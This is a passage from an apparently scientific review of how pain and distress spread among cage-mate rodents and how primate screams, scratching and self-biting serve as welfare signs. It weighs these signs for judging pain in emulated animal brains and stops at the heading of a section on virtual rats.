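The bystanders were more sensitive to von Frey filaments, and they also flicked their tails out of hot water sooner and licked a paw more after a weak dose of formalin.

To test whether smell alone could spread the hypersensitivity, the team mixed dirty bedding from the mice in withdrawal and their bystanders and put it in empty cages in a separate room that housed water-drinking mice. Within 24 hours those mice were hypersensitive too. Bedding from untreated mice had no effect.

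A bystander can stay sensitive after the demonstrator has recovered, so its sensitivity may reflect what the demonstrator went through earlier. When Smith and colleagues gave alcohol again to mice in withdrawal, the mice's thresholds returned to normal within four hours, but bystanders tested at the same time were still sensitive. Once the weekly withdrawals stopped, both groups recovered over about four days.

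One person did all the von Frey tests without knowing which mice in a room had received which treatment, but this blinding does not protect the most important comparison, which is between rooms. Mice in the same room also share its other conditions, which could explain a difference between rooms. Smith and colleagues reduced this problem by rotating the groups among rooms and running the bedding control twice. Later experiments, some of them very large, used pairs of mice and make it unlikely that the rooms caused the effect.

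### Why strangers count in one design and not in the other

Langford and colleagues found that mice in cylinders affected each other's pain responses only if they were cage mates. But when Smith and colleagues kept mice in shared rooms, mice from a different colony became as sensitive to pain as those that had arrived in the same shipment as the demonstrators.

Stress probably accounts for much of the difference. *Bridging the Translational Divide in Pain Research*, a review, describes experiments in which strangers received metyrapone, a drug that stops the body from making its main stress hormones, before the writhing test. They then writhed more in each other's company, as cage mates do. A drug that blocks the receptors for these hormones had a similar effect. Strangers therefore seem able to catch each other's pain, but the stress of sharing a small cylinder with an unknown mouse prevents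 it. Martin and colleagues note that only male strangers fail to writhe more together, which fits this explanation because unfamiliar male mice often fight. Mice in separate cages did not have to face a stranger, so stress interfered less.

The familiar mice and strangers in Smith and colleagues' study also differed less in familiarity than those labels suggest. The familiar mice had shared a cage in the laboratory for a week at most, although some had probably lived together at the supplier. Langford and colleagues' mice needed two to three weeks together. The strangers had probably been in the same room as the demonstrators for about two weeks before the test. The result therefore shows that a bystander need not have shared a cage with the demonstrator, but it doesn't establish that a complete stranger would show the same effect at first meeting.

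### One hour with a hurt cage mate

Monique Smith later joined Robert Malenka's laboratory at Stanford, where the team cut the exposure to an hour. As Sukel describes it, they injected one hind paw of a mouse with the adjuvant and left the mouse with its cage mate. The cage mate then had hyperalgesia in both hind paws for about four hours. Because only one of the injected mouse's paws was inflamed, the effect on both of the cage mate's paws suggests that the change begins in the cage mate's brain.

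The Stanford team also tested whether the bystanders were uncomfortable, not just quick to pull away. Bystanders and inflamed mice both preferred a room-temperature floor to a warm one, while control mice had no preference. Choosing where to stand takes more than a spinal reflex, so this is better evidence of pain than the von Frey test. Unfamiliar mice also spent longer sniffing bystanders than sniffing control mice. If this means that bystanders give off a cue too, hyperalgesia might pass along a chain to a mouse that has never been near the injured one. The bedding experiment can't settle this, because it used a mixture of bedding from mice in withdrawal and bystanders.

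Sha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Behavioral outcomes in the bystander and demonstrator male mice*, that 30 minutes of contact was enough to produce stable hyperalgesia and that longer contact made it last longer.

Relief can spread as well. The Stanford team injected both mice of a pair with adjuvant and gave only one of them morphine. The other mouse also became less sensitive to the filaments and less averse to the warm floor. Smith told Sukel that the effect looked as strong as the morphine's. An injured mouse may therefore respond less to touch because its companion is comfortable, and someone who tested its paw could underestimate the injury. The test could still be right about the pain, since the mouse's choice of floor suggests that it may have been in less pain.

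### The circuit in the bystander's brain

*Anterior Cingulate Cortex Contributes to Alcohol Withdrawal-Induced and Socially Transferred Hyperalgesia* (Smith, Walcott and colleagues, 2017) had already linked the effect to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain that is active in people both when they are in pain and when they see someone else in pain. The Stanford team traced the next step in the pathway to the nucleus accumbens, a deeper region involved in motivation and reward.

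They first labelled the neurons that were active while the bystander was with its hurt cage mate. Bystanders had more of these neurons in both regions than the inflamed mice did, and neurons in the cingulate connected directly to active ones in the accumbens. This shows only that the neurons are active at the right time, so the team used optogenetics to test whether the effect depends on them. In this method, researchers make chosen neurons sensitive to light and then switch them on or off through an optical fibre.

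Switching off the cingulate neurons prevented hyperalgesia in bystanders but did not change the inflamed mice's sensitivity. A mouse therefore needs these neurons to catch hyperalgesia from another mouse, but not to have it after an injury. Switching off only the connections from the cingulate to the accumbens during the hour of contact also impaired the transfer. Stimulating those connections prolonged the bystanders' hyperalgesia from hours to days.

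The spread of fear relied on a different path, from the cingulate to the amygdala. Mice that watched another mouse receive foot shocks still froze when the team switched off the path to the accumbens. The spread of pain relief did use the path to the accumbens. It is unclear how the same path can make a mouse more sensitive when it catches pain and less sensitive when it catches relief. Alexandra Klein and Nadine Gogolla, in a commentary that Sukel quotes, suggest that the path may reach different types of cell in the accumbens.

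### What the bystander smells

*CFA‐treated mice induce hyperalgesia in healthy mice via an olfactory mechanism* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on smell. The team injected male and female mice with the adjuvant, then exposed untreated mice of the same sex either to the injected mice or only to their bedding. An hour with either made the untreated mice hypersensitive to touch for three hours. When the team destroyed the odour-detecting lining of the untreated mice's noses, neither the bedding nor the injected mice had this effect.

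This seems to contradict Langford and colleagues, whose mice needed sight and could do without much of their sense of smell. *Validating Rat Model of Empathy for Pain*, a study of rats, proposes that sight matters most when animals first see each other or meet only briefly, and that other senses take over when there is little to see. The length of the encounter can't fully explain the difference, because Zhang and colleagues' bystanders needed smell even in an hour of direct contact. The visibility of the pain behaviour probably matters more, since writhing is easy to see but a mouse with an inflamed paw may do little that another mouse would notice.

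Zhang and colleagues also analysed the airborne compounds in the bedding. Bedding from the inflamed mice contained more compounds that the team associates with disease. The researchers did not show that any particular compound causes the hyperalgesia.

Studies have found conflicting evidence on whether bystanders become more sensitive to heat. In a 15-day version of the experiment, Zhang and colleagues' bystanders became sensitive to touch but did not pull a paw away from heat any faster than before. Smith and colleagues' bystanders responded faster to heat, as did the Stanford bystanders, but both groups were tested on the tail. The onlookers in the writhing experiment responded faster to heat on the paw, but they had watched a cage mate writhe rather than only smelling an inflamed one. For now, sensitivity to touch is the more dependable sign.

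In an abstract in *Symposia Abstracts*, Ryabinin reports the same effect in prairie voles, which have a different social structure from mice. Ryabinin, whose laboratory ran both the room and the odour experiments, also reports that mice avoid the smell of hyperalgesic mice.

### Some bystanders do not respond

Han, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Midbrain glutamatergic circuit mechanism of resilience to socially transferred allodynia*, put 209 male bystanders through the one-hour protocol. About 70% became more sensitive, and the other 30% had thresholds like those of control mice. When the team repeated the procedure with 112 of the bystanders a week or two later, 101 responded as they had before. Females split in similar proportions. A second hour of contact did not make the resistant mice more sensitive. These mice groomed and licked their hurt cage mates as much as the susceptible mice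 did.

Part of the difference lies in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region involved in reward. Some of its excitatory neurons were more active in the resistant mice. Han and colleagues used a method called chemogenetics to alter these neurons so that a particular drug would switch them on or off. Switching them on before the contact raised the share of resistant mice from 29% to 83%. The share fell back to 33% the next time, without the drug. Switching the neurons off made resistant mice susceptible.

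The neurons also relieve pain directly when active, which could have produced the same result without changing what the bystanders caught from their cage mates. The team therefore tested the mice four hours after the contact, since the direct effect lasted less than two hours.

A later overview, *Neural mechanisms of pain susceptibility and resilience* (Han, Ai and colleagues, 2025), describes a second group of neurons, in the brainstem, that makes mice more susceptible. It lists genes and social rank among the possible causes that still need study.

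The bystander's susceptibility also seems to affect the demonstrator. Sha and colleagues found that inflamed mice became somewhat less sensitive after 24 hours with a bystander, but only if the bystander caught the hyperalgesia. This is a form of social buffering, and it means the two animals can change each other's thresholds in opposite directions.

### The effect of early life

Mice separated from their mothers as pups are less likely to catch pain from a cage mate as adults. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Dysfunction of the paraventricular thalamus–prelimbic cortex circuit underlies maternal separation–induced deficits*, took pups away from their mothers for six hours a day for a week, starting when the pups were seven days old. As adults, these mice spent 30 minutes with a familiar cage mate that had bee venom in its paw. Ordinary mice became hypersensitive for at least four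 hours after such a meeting, but the separated mice mostly did not. The separated mice otherwise had normal sensitivity to touch and heat, and normal anxiety, sociability and movement.

Separation between two and seven days of age also blocked the effect, but separation in the third week did little. When the team extended contact to an hour, the separated mice developed some hyperalgesia, but it was weaker than in ordinary mice and affected fewer of them.

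The separated mice may not have noticed that anything was wrong. Given a choice between a hurt stranger and an unhurt one, ordinary mice spent more time sniffing the hurt one, while separated mice sniffed both about equally.

The team traced the problem to the paraventricular thalamus, a small region near the middle of the brain, and its connections to the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex. Excitatory neurons in this part of the thalamus became more active when ordinary mice had contact with a hurt cage mate, but not when separated mice did. Switching off the pathway to the prelimbic cortex stopped ordinary mice from catching hyperalgesia, and switching it on in separated mice restored the effect. Connections from the same part of the thalamus to the nucleus accumbens made no difference, so this pathway differs from the one the Stanford team found.

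The researchers found nothing wrong with the thalamic neurons at 14 days of age, right after the separation. The neurons became less excitable only later in development.

Stroking the separated pups prevented much of the damage. The researchers stroked their backs at three centimetres a second, in four five-minute rounds a day for a week. As adults, these mice developed hyperalgesia around a hurt cage mate, and they again preferred to sniff hurt strangers. Stroking did not make normally raised mice more responsive. Pups seem to need a certain amount of touch in their first two weeks, and a person can supply at least part of it.

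### Strains and species

Some strains of mice do not show the effect. Martin and colleagues tested two that researchers use as models of autism: BTBR mice, and mice without the gene *Fmr1*. Neither strain preferred another mouse's company to an object, and neither showed more pain beside a hurt cage mate. The BTBR mice writhed so much when alone that they may have had little room to writhe more. The formalin test does not have this problem, because in it they licked less than ordinary mice. Martin and colleagues suggest that these mice may not perceive their partner's pain.

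*Visual and olfactory signals of conspecifics induce emotional contagion in mice* (2024) reports that a strain descended from wild Japanese mice was more sensitive to others' pain than C57BL/6J, the strain used in most experiments on social transfer. Models built from different strains may therefore behave quite differently.

Rats can also develop hyperalgesia from a cage mate, according to Segelcke, Linnemann and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral Voluntary and Social Bioassays*. They injected cancer cells into a shin bone of some rats and dead cancer cells into others, and housed the rats in same-sex pairs. After 17 days, rats that had received dead cells were more sensitive to touch in both hind paws if they lived with a tumour-bearing rat, but not if their cage mate had also received dead cells. The effect appeared in both sexes. Sensitivity to heat did not change significantly.

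This is weak evidence on its own, because there were only four such bystanders of each sex and the person doing the von Frey tests could see which rats had tumours. One result is also hard to reconcile with social transfer. When two rats with tumours lived together, each was a potential bystander to the other, so their uninjured paws should also have become sensitive, but they did not. A rat in pain may pay less attention to its companion, or its own injury may mask the effect, but the groups were too small to tell.

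### Pain, stress or the smell of illness?

A bystander might be reacting to something other than its neighbour's pain. Stress and illness can both make a rodent more sensitive to touch, and a hurt mouse may frighten its neighbours or smell sick.

Some evidence suggests that stress plays a part. Smith and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which mice that lived for weeks with nerve-injured cage mates became more sensitive to pain and more anxious. *Sensory and Affective Dimensions of Pain and Anxiety Like Behaviors Are Altered* reports that watching a cage mate in pain changed rats' anxiety-like behaviour as well as their responses to painful stimuli. *The Locus Coeruleus–Norepinephrine System Mediates Empathy for Pain*, also a study of rats, traces the increased sensitivity to pain to the brain's noradrenaline system, which is also involved in general arousal.

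Smith and colleagues found no signs of stress in their bystander mice. The bystanders had normal levels of corticosterone, the main stress hormone in rodents. They ventured onto the exposed arms of a raised maze as often as other mice and did not startle more at loud noises. Neither metyrapone nor the anti-anxiety drug diazepam reduced their hyperalgesia. But the mice received these drugs 20 minutes before the test, after they had been exposed to the withdrawn mice. The results show that continuing stress does not maintain the hyperalgesia, but as the team acknowledges, stress could still have started it.

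Later work fills part of this gap. Switching off the path from the cingulate to the accumbens protected bystanders, which it should not have done if they had caught only fear, because fear spreads by another path. In the writhing test, stress hormones also appear to prevent strangers from catching pain. Stress is therefore unlikely to explain the effect in mice, though it may well contribute in rats that watch a cage mate up close.

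Illness is harder to rule out. The adjuvant contains killed tuberculosis bacteria, so an inflamed mouse may smell like an infected one, and the compounds that Zhang, Luo and colleagues found in the bedding support this possibility. Withdrawal from alcohol or morphine involves no infection and has the same effect on bystanders, but an animal in withdrawal is also unwell.

The spread of pain relief is stronger evidence that bystanders respond to more than the smell of inflammation. Morphine eases pain but leaves the adjuvant in the paw, so if bystanders responded only to that smell, a partner on morphine should have affected them much as any other inflamed partner would. But morphine also changes other things about a mouse, including how it moves and perhaps how it smells. A cleaner test would numb the demonstrator's paw with a local anaesthetic, leave the inflammation in place, and check whether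 the animal's bedding still sensitised other mice.

*Empathic behavior according to the state of others in mice* provides some indirect evidence that mice respond to pain in others. Mice were particularly interested in mice that had been given formalin, but not in those that were under anaesthetic or had swollen limbs. They seem to have been responding to how a hurt mouse behaves rather than to visible damage or stillness. But the experiment measured interest, not hyperalgesia, and the preference disappeared when the mice could not see each other, so it provides little evidence about the role of smell.

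On this evidence, a hypersensitive bystander is a good sign that something is wrong with a neighbour, but a weaker sign that the neighbour is in pain. Knowing that something is wrong is already useful to an animal's keeper. However, the bystander's threshold is not a reliable measure of how much pain the neighbour feels. In the alcohol experiments, female bystanders were more sensitive than the mice going through withdrawal beside them.

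### What the transfer requires

The demonstrator needs a body that gives off the cue. If the cue is an odour, the body needs the chemistry that produces it, not just a nervous system and muscles. It also has to keep producing the odour, since bystanders recover within days once the source stops. If the cue is visible, as with writhing, the body has to move in a way that another mouse can recognise.

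The cue must also reach the bystander. Smith and colleagues point out that their open wire lids may have made the transfer unusually easy, and that filter lids or filtered air might weaken it. Ordinary differences in caging could therefore determine whether a laboratory sees the effect. Recorded calls can also produce hyperalgesia, so sound may be another route.

Finally, the bystander needs the right senses and brain circuits, and it must have developed normally enough to use them. An emulation of an adult brain would not have to simulate the animal's first two weeks with its mother, but it would have to include the effects of that period, such as how easily thalamic neurons fire, which a connectome does not record. Even a perfect emulation of one of the 30% of mice that resist the transfer would show no change beside a neighbour in pain.

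## What do primate cries, scratching and self-injury say about pain?

A monkey that screams, scratches or bites itself is often suffering, but uninjured monkeys do these things too, and how much they do them depends on their company. As with rodent calls, it is hard to tell pain from fear, social tension and loneliness. Most of the evidence comes from chimpanzees and macaques, the monkeys that laboratories use most.

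### Chimpanzees scream differently when a possible ally is near

An audience effect is a change in an animal's signalling that depends on who is there to perceive it. *Chimpanzees modify recruitment screams as a function of audience composition* (Slocombe and Zuberbühler, 2007) reports one in the screams of wild chimpanzees in Uganda. The study analysed 84 bouts of screaming by 21 victims of aggression. Each victim's screams were sampled from two severe attacks, in which the aggressor hit or chased it, and two mild ones, in which the aggressor only threatened it or charged through the group.

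Victims of severe attacks gave longer and higher-pitched screams, with most of the energy later in each scream. A statistical classifier using nine acoustic measurements correctly identified the kind of attack that had prompted 81% of the screams.

The screams also depended on the rank of nearby chimpanzees. In severe attacks, victims' screams averaged 0.58 seconds if at least one listener matched or outranked the aggressor, and 0.39 seconds if none did. The longer screams resembled screams from worse attacks, but the attacks were, if anything, less violent. The aggressor made physical contact in 36% of the severe attacks with a high-ranking listener and 64% of those without one. In mild attacks, the listeners' rank made almost no difference.

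This makes sense if victims scream to get help. Other chimpanzees stepped in after 16 of the 84 incidents, for example by attacking the aggressor or embracing the victim, and in 13 of these cases the helper ranked at least as high as the aggressor. Whether exaggerating works is less clear. Victims of severe attacks got help in 10 of 31 cases when a high-ranking listener was present and in 2 of 11 when none was, a difference that could easily be chance.

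Slocombe and Zuberbühler ruled out some simpler explanations. Group size made no difference, and a high-ranking male had the effect only if he ranked at least as high as the aggressor. However, the main comparison was between 12 victims with a powerful listener and nine other victims without one, so differences between individuals could explain some of the result.

The researchers leave open what goes on in the victim's mind. The victim may intend to mislead the listener, or it may feel different when a possible ally is near. In either case, a person who judged the severity of an attack by the length of the screams would be misled, because the presence of an audience alone seems to make them about 50% longer.

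Other chimpanzees can also learn from screams. Slocombe, Kaller and colleagues (2010), in *Chimpanzees Extract Social Information from Agonistic Screams*, played recordings of fights to chimpanzees that could not see the supposed fighters. The listeners looked longer when the calls implied a fight that went against the existing ranking.

Alarm calls depend on the audience too. In *Chimpanzee Alarm Call Production Meets Key Criteria for Intentionality*, Schel, Townsend and colleagues (2013) showed wild chimpanzees a model python. The chimpanzees gave two of their three types of alarm call when friends arrived, and watched their audience as they called. *Audience effects in sooty mangabey agonistic behavior* (Quintero, Touitou and colleagues, 2025) reviews similar evidence from monkeys. Male Thomas langurs keep calling at a model predator until every group member has answered. Male blue monkeys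 call more at a simulated eagle if other group members are close to it, although this could be because the situation upsets them more.

The benefits a victim can get from screaming differ between species. Chimpanzee bystanders sometimes help the victim, but according to Quintero and colleagues, vervet monkeys mostly side with the aggressor. A vervet that screams may therefore be taking a risk. In *Correlates of social role and conflict severity*, Mercier, Déaux and colleagues (2019) note that researchers knew little about vervets' screams even after decades of studying the species. An emulated vervet and an emulated chimpanzee with the same injury might call quite differently around the same companions.

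### Do any of these calls indicate pain?

These experiments did not measure pain. Slocombe and Zuberbühler's severe category included chases in which the aggressor never touched the victim, and these made up 24 of the 42 severe attacks. The screams did change gradually across four levels of aggression, from threats to beatings, so being hit may also affect them. But the formal tests compared only severe attacks with mild ones, and fear of what the aggressor might do next would explain the results as well as pain does.

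Alarm calls at a python or an eagle have more to do with danger than with injury. Monkeys separated from their companions also call: macaques often give clear, musical coos, and marmosets give loud whistles called phees. These calls help the monkey find its group, so an isolated monkey might call repeatedly even when nothing is wrong with its body.

To link a call to pain, researchers would need to show that animals call more after an injury and less after a painkiller while their company stays the same, as Kurejova and colleagues did in mice. It would also help to show that a painkiller reduces the calling more than an anxiety drug does. Without such tests, a scream is good evidence that something is wrong but doesn't reliably show what.

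Silence can also be a bad sign. The NC3Rs, the UK's national centre for replacing, refining and reducing animal research, publishes guidance on macaques called *Behavioural indicators*. It lists little or no vocalisation among the possible signs of poor welfare, along with a lack of curiosity and a failure to use the whole enclosure. It also lists alarm calls among the signs of fear and distress.

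The guidance recommends first establishing what is normal for the species and the individual. This would be as hard for a macaque emulated alone as for a rat.

### Scratching as a sign of anxiety

Monkeys often scratch, groom themselves, yawn or shake their bodies for no obvious reason. Ethologists call these actions displacement activities, and Maestripieri, Schino and colleagues (1992) argued in *A modest proposal* that they could serve as a measure of emotion. Observers can count them without touching the animal.

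The best evidence comes from a drug experiment. In *Primate displacement activities as an ethopharmacological model of anxiety*, Schino, Perretta and Taglioni (1996) gave seven group-living male macaques several doses each of lorazepam, which reduces anxiety, and FG 7142, which causes it. The males scratched, groomed themselves and shook less at higher doses of lorazepam, and more at higher doses of FG 7142. Drowsiness might explain the decrease, but it can't explain the increase.

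Maestripieri and colleagues describe earlier experiments with similar results. A different anxiety-inducing drug made rhesus macaques scratch more while restrained in a chair. Lorazepam reduced scratching in female long-tailed macaques, especially low-ranking ones, which may have had more to be anxious about.

A dominant neighbour can affect a monkey much as an anxiety-inducing drug does. Female long-tailed macaques groom themselves more when they are within a metre of the top-ranking male than when they are alone, and macaques near him also scratch more. Maestripieri and colleagues suggest that such a monkey is torn between approaching the male and getting out of his way. When rhesus macaques gathered at a feeding site, those in the middle of the hierarchy scratched most. The top-ranking animals could take the food and the lowest-ranking ones could stay away, but those in between had to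 decide whether to risk trying for the food.

Macaques also scratch much more after another macaque has attacked them. The scratching dies down much faster if the victim and the aggressor make peace, which suggests that wounds and ruffled fur don't fully explain it. Maestripieri and colleagues think the scratching reflects worry about another attack, which is less likely after a reconciliation. They are probably right, but the finding doesn't rule out pain, because friendly contact might also ease the pain of a bite, just as a familiar companion can reduce writhing in mice.

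Monkeys and apes can scratch for non-social reasons. *Evaluating Self-Directed Behaviours and Their Association with Emotional Arousal*, a study of bonobos, cites experiments in which apes and monkeys scratched or touched themselves more when a task on a computer or apparatus became harder or when they answered incorrectly. An itch can also make a monkey scratch. In *Scratch that itch*, a study of Japanese macaques, Duboscq, Romano and colleagues (2016) considered lice, temperature and rainfall alongside social causes, because researchers had often looked at only one kind of explanation at a time.

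*Watching others in a positive state does not induce optimism bias* reports that marmosets scratched more in a test that followed a pleasant experience, although the researchers had predicted more scratching after an unpleasant one.

The drug experiments therefore support treating scratching as a sign of anxiety, not of pain. Lorazepam is not a painkiller, and Schino and colleagues' monkeys had no painful condition. Pain may well make a monkey anxious enough to scratch more, but an observer can't tell from the scratching which of the many causes of anxiety is responsible.

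Maestripieri and colleagues found little evidence that monkeys scratch to communicate. If scratching is a cue rather than a signal, a monkey has no reason to stop scratching when no other monkey is watching. But a lone monkey also has no dominant neighbour to make it nervous, so a lone macaque in pain might scratch less than a healthy one that lives beside a dominant animal.

A monkey's scratching may also reflect another monkey's state. *Why help others?*, a review, describes an experiment in which Japanese macaques scratched themselves after watching another macaque scratch. Barbary macaques also groomed themselves more when near a stressed companion. These responses could be a spread of emotion, as in the cage mates of hurt mice, or simple imitation. An observer counting one monkey's scratches in a group could therefore be measuring its neighbour's distress.

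### Why macaques bite themselves

Some captive macaques injure themselves, most often by biting their arms or legs. *A Rhesus Monkey Model of Non-suicidal Self-Injury* (Novak and Meyer, 2021) reports that 11 to 15% of the monkeys at three large research facilities had wounded themselves badly enough to appear in the veterinary records. Changes in how facilities keep monkeys have since cut the figure to between 1 and 5%.

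The older figures for monkeys in single cages are similar. *Risk factors for self-injurious behavior in captive rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)* (Jorgensen, Kinsey and Novak, 1998) found that 14% of 188 singly housed males bit themselves. *Self-injurious behavior in rhesus monkeys* (Novak, 2003) found veterinary records of self-inflicted wounds for 14% of another singly housed population, which was mostly male.

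The rate of self-injury in singly housed rhesus monkeys depends on whether it includes biting that leaves no wound. Lutz, Well and Novak (2003), in *Stereotypic and self-injurious behavior in rhesus macaques*, surveyed 362 of these monkeys and saw at least one abnormal behaviour in 321 of them, most often pacing. *Euthanasia of a macaque with self-injurious behavior in a visual neuroscience laboratory* (Horton, 2026) describes what seems to be the same survey and reports that 25% of the monkeys bit themselves, but vets found a wound on only 11%.

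Isolation is one of the main risk factors for self-injury. The self-biting males in Jorgensen and colleagues' study had been caged alone for longer than the other males, and from a younger age. Early life matters even more. In one study that Novak and Meyer describe, 14 monkeys raised by people in a nursery developed self-injury for every one raised by its mother.

These correlations alone don't show that isolation causes self-injury, because monkeys caged alone differ from others in other ways too. Laboratories often house monkeys alone for experiments, and the risk of self-injury also rises with the number of times staff restrain and sedate a monkey for veterinary procedures. Some of those monkeys may also have been in pain. But some monkeys injured themselves less once they got a companion, which suggests that isolation itself contributes. New toys and feeding puzzles mostly made no difference.

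Horton's report describes Jude, a five-year-old male macaque who lived in his own cage but could see and interact with another monkey through a transparent panel. Nine days after the laboratory removed that monkey, Jude began to bite his ankle, though he had no known injury or illness. A third macaque remained in the room, but black paint on the panels kept it and Jude from seeing each other. Staff moved Jude to a room by himself for a day, which did not help, and he was put down 11 days after the biting began. Horton accepts that the timing may be a coincidence. But the case shows that a monkey can bite itself repeatedly without a painful condition that vets can find, and that losing sight of a neighbour is a plausible trigger.

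The staff also disagreed about how often Jude bit himself. The veterinary team first reported about one episode a minute and later more than 50 a day, while Horton's laboratory recorded about one an hour.

Withdrawal also depends on whether a monkey has company. *Depressive-like behavioral response of adult male rhesus monkeys* reports that observers at one centre saw a withdrawn, depressed-looking posture in 18.9% of singly housed rhesus monkeys but only 0.9% of those living in pairs. The figures are approximate because monkeys moved between the two kinds of housing, but counting errors are unlikely to explain a roughly twentyfold difference. Someone who saw only the posture could easily mistake it for a sign of illness or pain.

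Self-injury is a poor measure of pain in an animal living alone because isolation can also cause it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 14% of pain-free monkeys living alone bite themselves and that pain raises this to 20%. Among monkeys with companions, suppose that pain raises it from 2% to 8%. Pain adds six percentage points in both cases. But if an observer initially gives pain a 50% chance and then sees self-biting, the probability of pain rises to 80% for a monkey with companions and only to about 59% for one living alone.

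Pain sometimes contributes to self-injury. Novak and Meyer mention monkeys that began to injure themselves after developing reactive arthritis, an inflammation of the joints. Blaming loneliness without looking for a physical cause would therefore be a mistake.

Anxiety doesn't fully explain self-injury, either. In their home cages, monkeys that injure themselves scratch no more than other monkeys, and they behaved less anxiously than others when a stranger stared at them. Diazepam, an anti-anxiety drug of the same type as lorazepam, reduced wounding in four of eight monkeys, but the other four got worse. Scratching and self-injury are therefore not mild and severe signs of the same thing.

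Some monkeys may bite themselves because it brings relief. In ten self-injuring monkeys, heart rate rose just before a bite and returned to normal soon afterwards. Naltrexone, which blocks opioids, reduced self-injury for months after treatment ended. Novak and Meyer suggest that biting releases the body's own opioids, and that monkeys stop when biting no longer rewards them. If so, a bite wound is better evidence of pain after the bite than of pain that led to it.

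Attention from people can also encourage self-injury. Novak and Meyer cite a baboon that injured itself because its keepers responded. An emulated monkey might learn to do the same if its operators stepped in whenever it bit itself.

### How welfare assessors rank the signs

Truelove, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *The identification of effective welfare indicators for laboratory-housed macaques*, asked experts which of 115 measures they would use to assess the welfare of laboratory macaques. The experts answered anonymously in two rounds and saw a summary of the group's answers before the second round. A measure passed if at least 70% of the panel agreed that it was valid (it reflects welfare), reliable (different people get the same result) and feasible (an assessor has the time and means to use it). Thirty-nine experts completed both rounds, 35 of them from North America.

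The experts accepted 44 of the 61 measures of the environment, such as cage furniture and ventilation, but only 12 of the 54 measures of the animals themselves. Self-harm ranked highest among the animal measures, and all 39 experts considered it valid. Social enrichment, which includes giving a monkey companions, ranked highest among the environmental ones. These two measures overlap, because monkeys without companions are more likely to harm themselves. A high rate of self-harm may therefore partly reflect a lack of companions, which an assessor could see by looking at the cages.

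The 12 accepted animal measures include appetite, body weight, huddled posture, laboured breathing and repetitive behaviour such as pacing, but none is a call. Signs of anxiety, which in macaques include scratching, were not accepted because too few experts thought assessors could measure them reliably.

There were few animal measures partly because of the task. Truelove and colleagues asked the panel to imagine inspecting about 500 macaques in 25 rooms, where nobody would have time to count scratches. In a simulation, a program could count every scratch, so some measures the experts rejected as unreliable or impractical might become usable. But better counts would not make it any clearer what the scratching meant.

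The panel accepted pacing, but agreement among experts is not the same as evidence. *Pacing behaviour in laboratory macaques is an unreliable indicator of acute stress* reports a test of whether macaques pace more around the time of a hostile encounter. The researchers checked that the encounters were stressful by looking at scratching, body shaking and self-grooming, because drug experiments support these as signs of stress. Pacing may still reflect long-term problems.

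A second consultation reached similar conclusions about self-harm and companionship. Prescott, Leach and Truelove (2023), in *Harmonisation of welfare indicators for macaques and marmosets*, surveyed 73 people at an NC3Rs meeting, most of them based in the UK. At least 70% endorsed the following as welfare indicators for macaques: self-harm, social enrichment, cage dimensions, body weight, appetite, health monitoring, staff training and training with rewards. The most important measures for marmosets included body weight, injuries, huddled posture and blood in excreta, but not self-harm.

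This support is only partly independent, because Prescott and colleagues gave their respondents the measures that Truelove and colleagues' panel had already accepted. Respondents could suggest others, but the list they were given did not include scratching or calls.

Prescott and colleagues used both consultations to write a protocol for assessing macaques. Leach explains in NC3Rs' *Harmonising welfare indicators for non-human primates* that the protocol is meant to assess general wellness and to supplement tools for particular procedures, so it is not a test for pain.

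A newer tool relies even less on signs of pain in the animals. In *Development of a novel primate welfare assessment tool for research macaques*, Paterson, O'Malley and colleagues (2024) drew up 133 items for 13 research sites in four countries and weighted each from 1 to 5 by its effect on welfare. Having a compatible companion is weighted 5, and the absence of abnormal behaviour is weighted 4. The tool assumes that staff know what a macaque in pain looks like. Its three items on pain cover whether staff can recognise it, whether the site has a policy on treating it, and whether each animal gets a dose suited to its weight.

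### What macaques do after surgery

Descovich, Richmond and colleagues (2019), in *Opportunities for refinement in neuroscience*, looked for signs of pain more directly. They watched 36 rhesus macaques having operations for neuroscience research, and recorded their behaviour and facial expressions at four times: before surgery, after the anaesthetic had worn off, the next morning before another dose of painkiller, and after that dose. They expected the most pain the next morning, before the painkiller.

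The monkeys were most likely to tighten their lips and chew at that time, and least likely to run. Descovich and colleagues therefore proposed these three changes as possible signs of pain.

Other changes seemed to show that a monkey was unwell, but not specifically that it was in pain. After surgery, the monkeys half-closed their eyes, leaned their heads and shook their bodies more, but according to NC3Rs' *Behavioural assessment of wellness and pain in macaques*, the extra painkiller did not reduce these behaviours. Body shaking is also one of the displacement activities that anti-anxiety drugs reduce, so it may reflect anxiety after the operation.

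This study gives better evidence about pain than the studies of screaming or scratching because it compared the monkeys' behaviour before and after a painkiller, but it is still preliminary. All the monkeys received standard pain relief throughout, so the differences in pain may have been small. Age, sex and the type of operation also affected behaviour. The monkeys may also have behaved differently after the painkiller because staff had visited and they had had longer to recover.

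Chewing is the least convincing of the three signs, because anxiety may also cause it. Maestripieri and colleagues cite an experiment in which an anxiety-inducing drug made macaques chew, and an observation that when a dominant animal approaches, macaques may chew things they would not normally eat. Running less could also result from weakness or nausea. A monkey that shows all three signs and loses them after a painkiller would be much stronger evidence of pain than one that only chews.

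### Which signs need company?

Some signs can't occur in a solitary animal. A victim's scream requires an aggressor, and an exaggerated scream also requires a listener of the right rank. Nervousness beside a dominant male and bite wounds from a cage mate require other animals too. If a macaque emulated alone showed none of these signs, its operators would learn nothing about whether it was in pain.

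Other signs occur in lone animals too, but company can increase or reduce them. A tense neighbour makes a macaque scratch more, while grooming by a friendly one makes it scratch less. Companions tend to reduce self-injury, withdrawn postures and other abnormal behaviour. Alarm calls often depend on who is near, and coos and phees are most useful to a monkey when its companions are out of reach. An emulated macaque might scratch little and bite itself often simply because it lived alone. To interpret either behaviour, observers would need to compare the emulated macaque with living ones in similar housing, and preferably also test how it responds to a painkiller or a companion.

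A macaque can show lip tightening, chewing, reduced running, half-closed eyes and loss of appetite without another monkey present. These are therefore the best signs to begin with when a macaque is emulated alone, provided that the simulated body has a face and jaw that can show them. Company may still affect these signs, since a macaque might run from a cage mate despite a sore leg or lose its appetite because a companion has gone.

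## What has to be simulated before an emulated animal can call, hear or smell another?

An emulated macaque would need only a brain and a face with working muscles to tighten its lips. It would also need lungs, a larynx and air to call to another animal, and the other animal would need an ear. In a rodent, a call starts with neurons in the midbrain. Neurons in the brainstem coordinate it with breathing, the larynx turns the breath into sound, and air carries the sound to the listener's ear. If any of these parts is missing, the listener hears nothing, whatever state the caller is in.

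### Virtual rats have no voice

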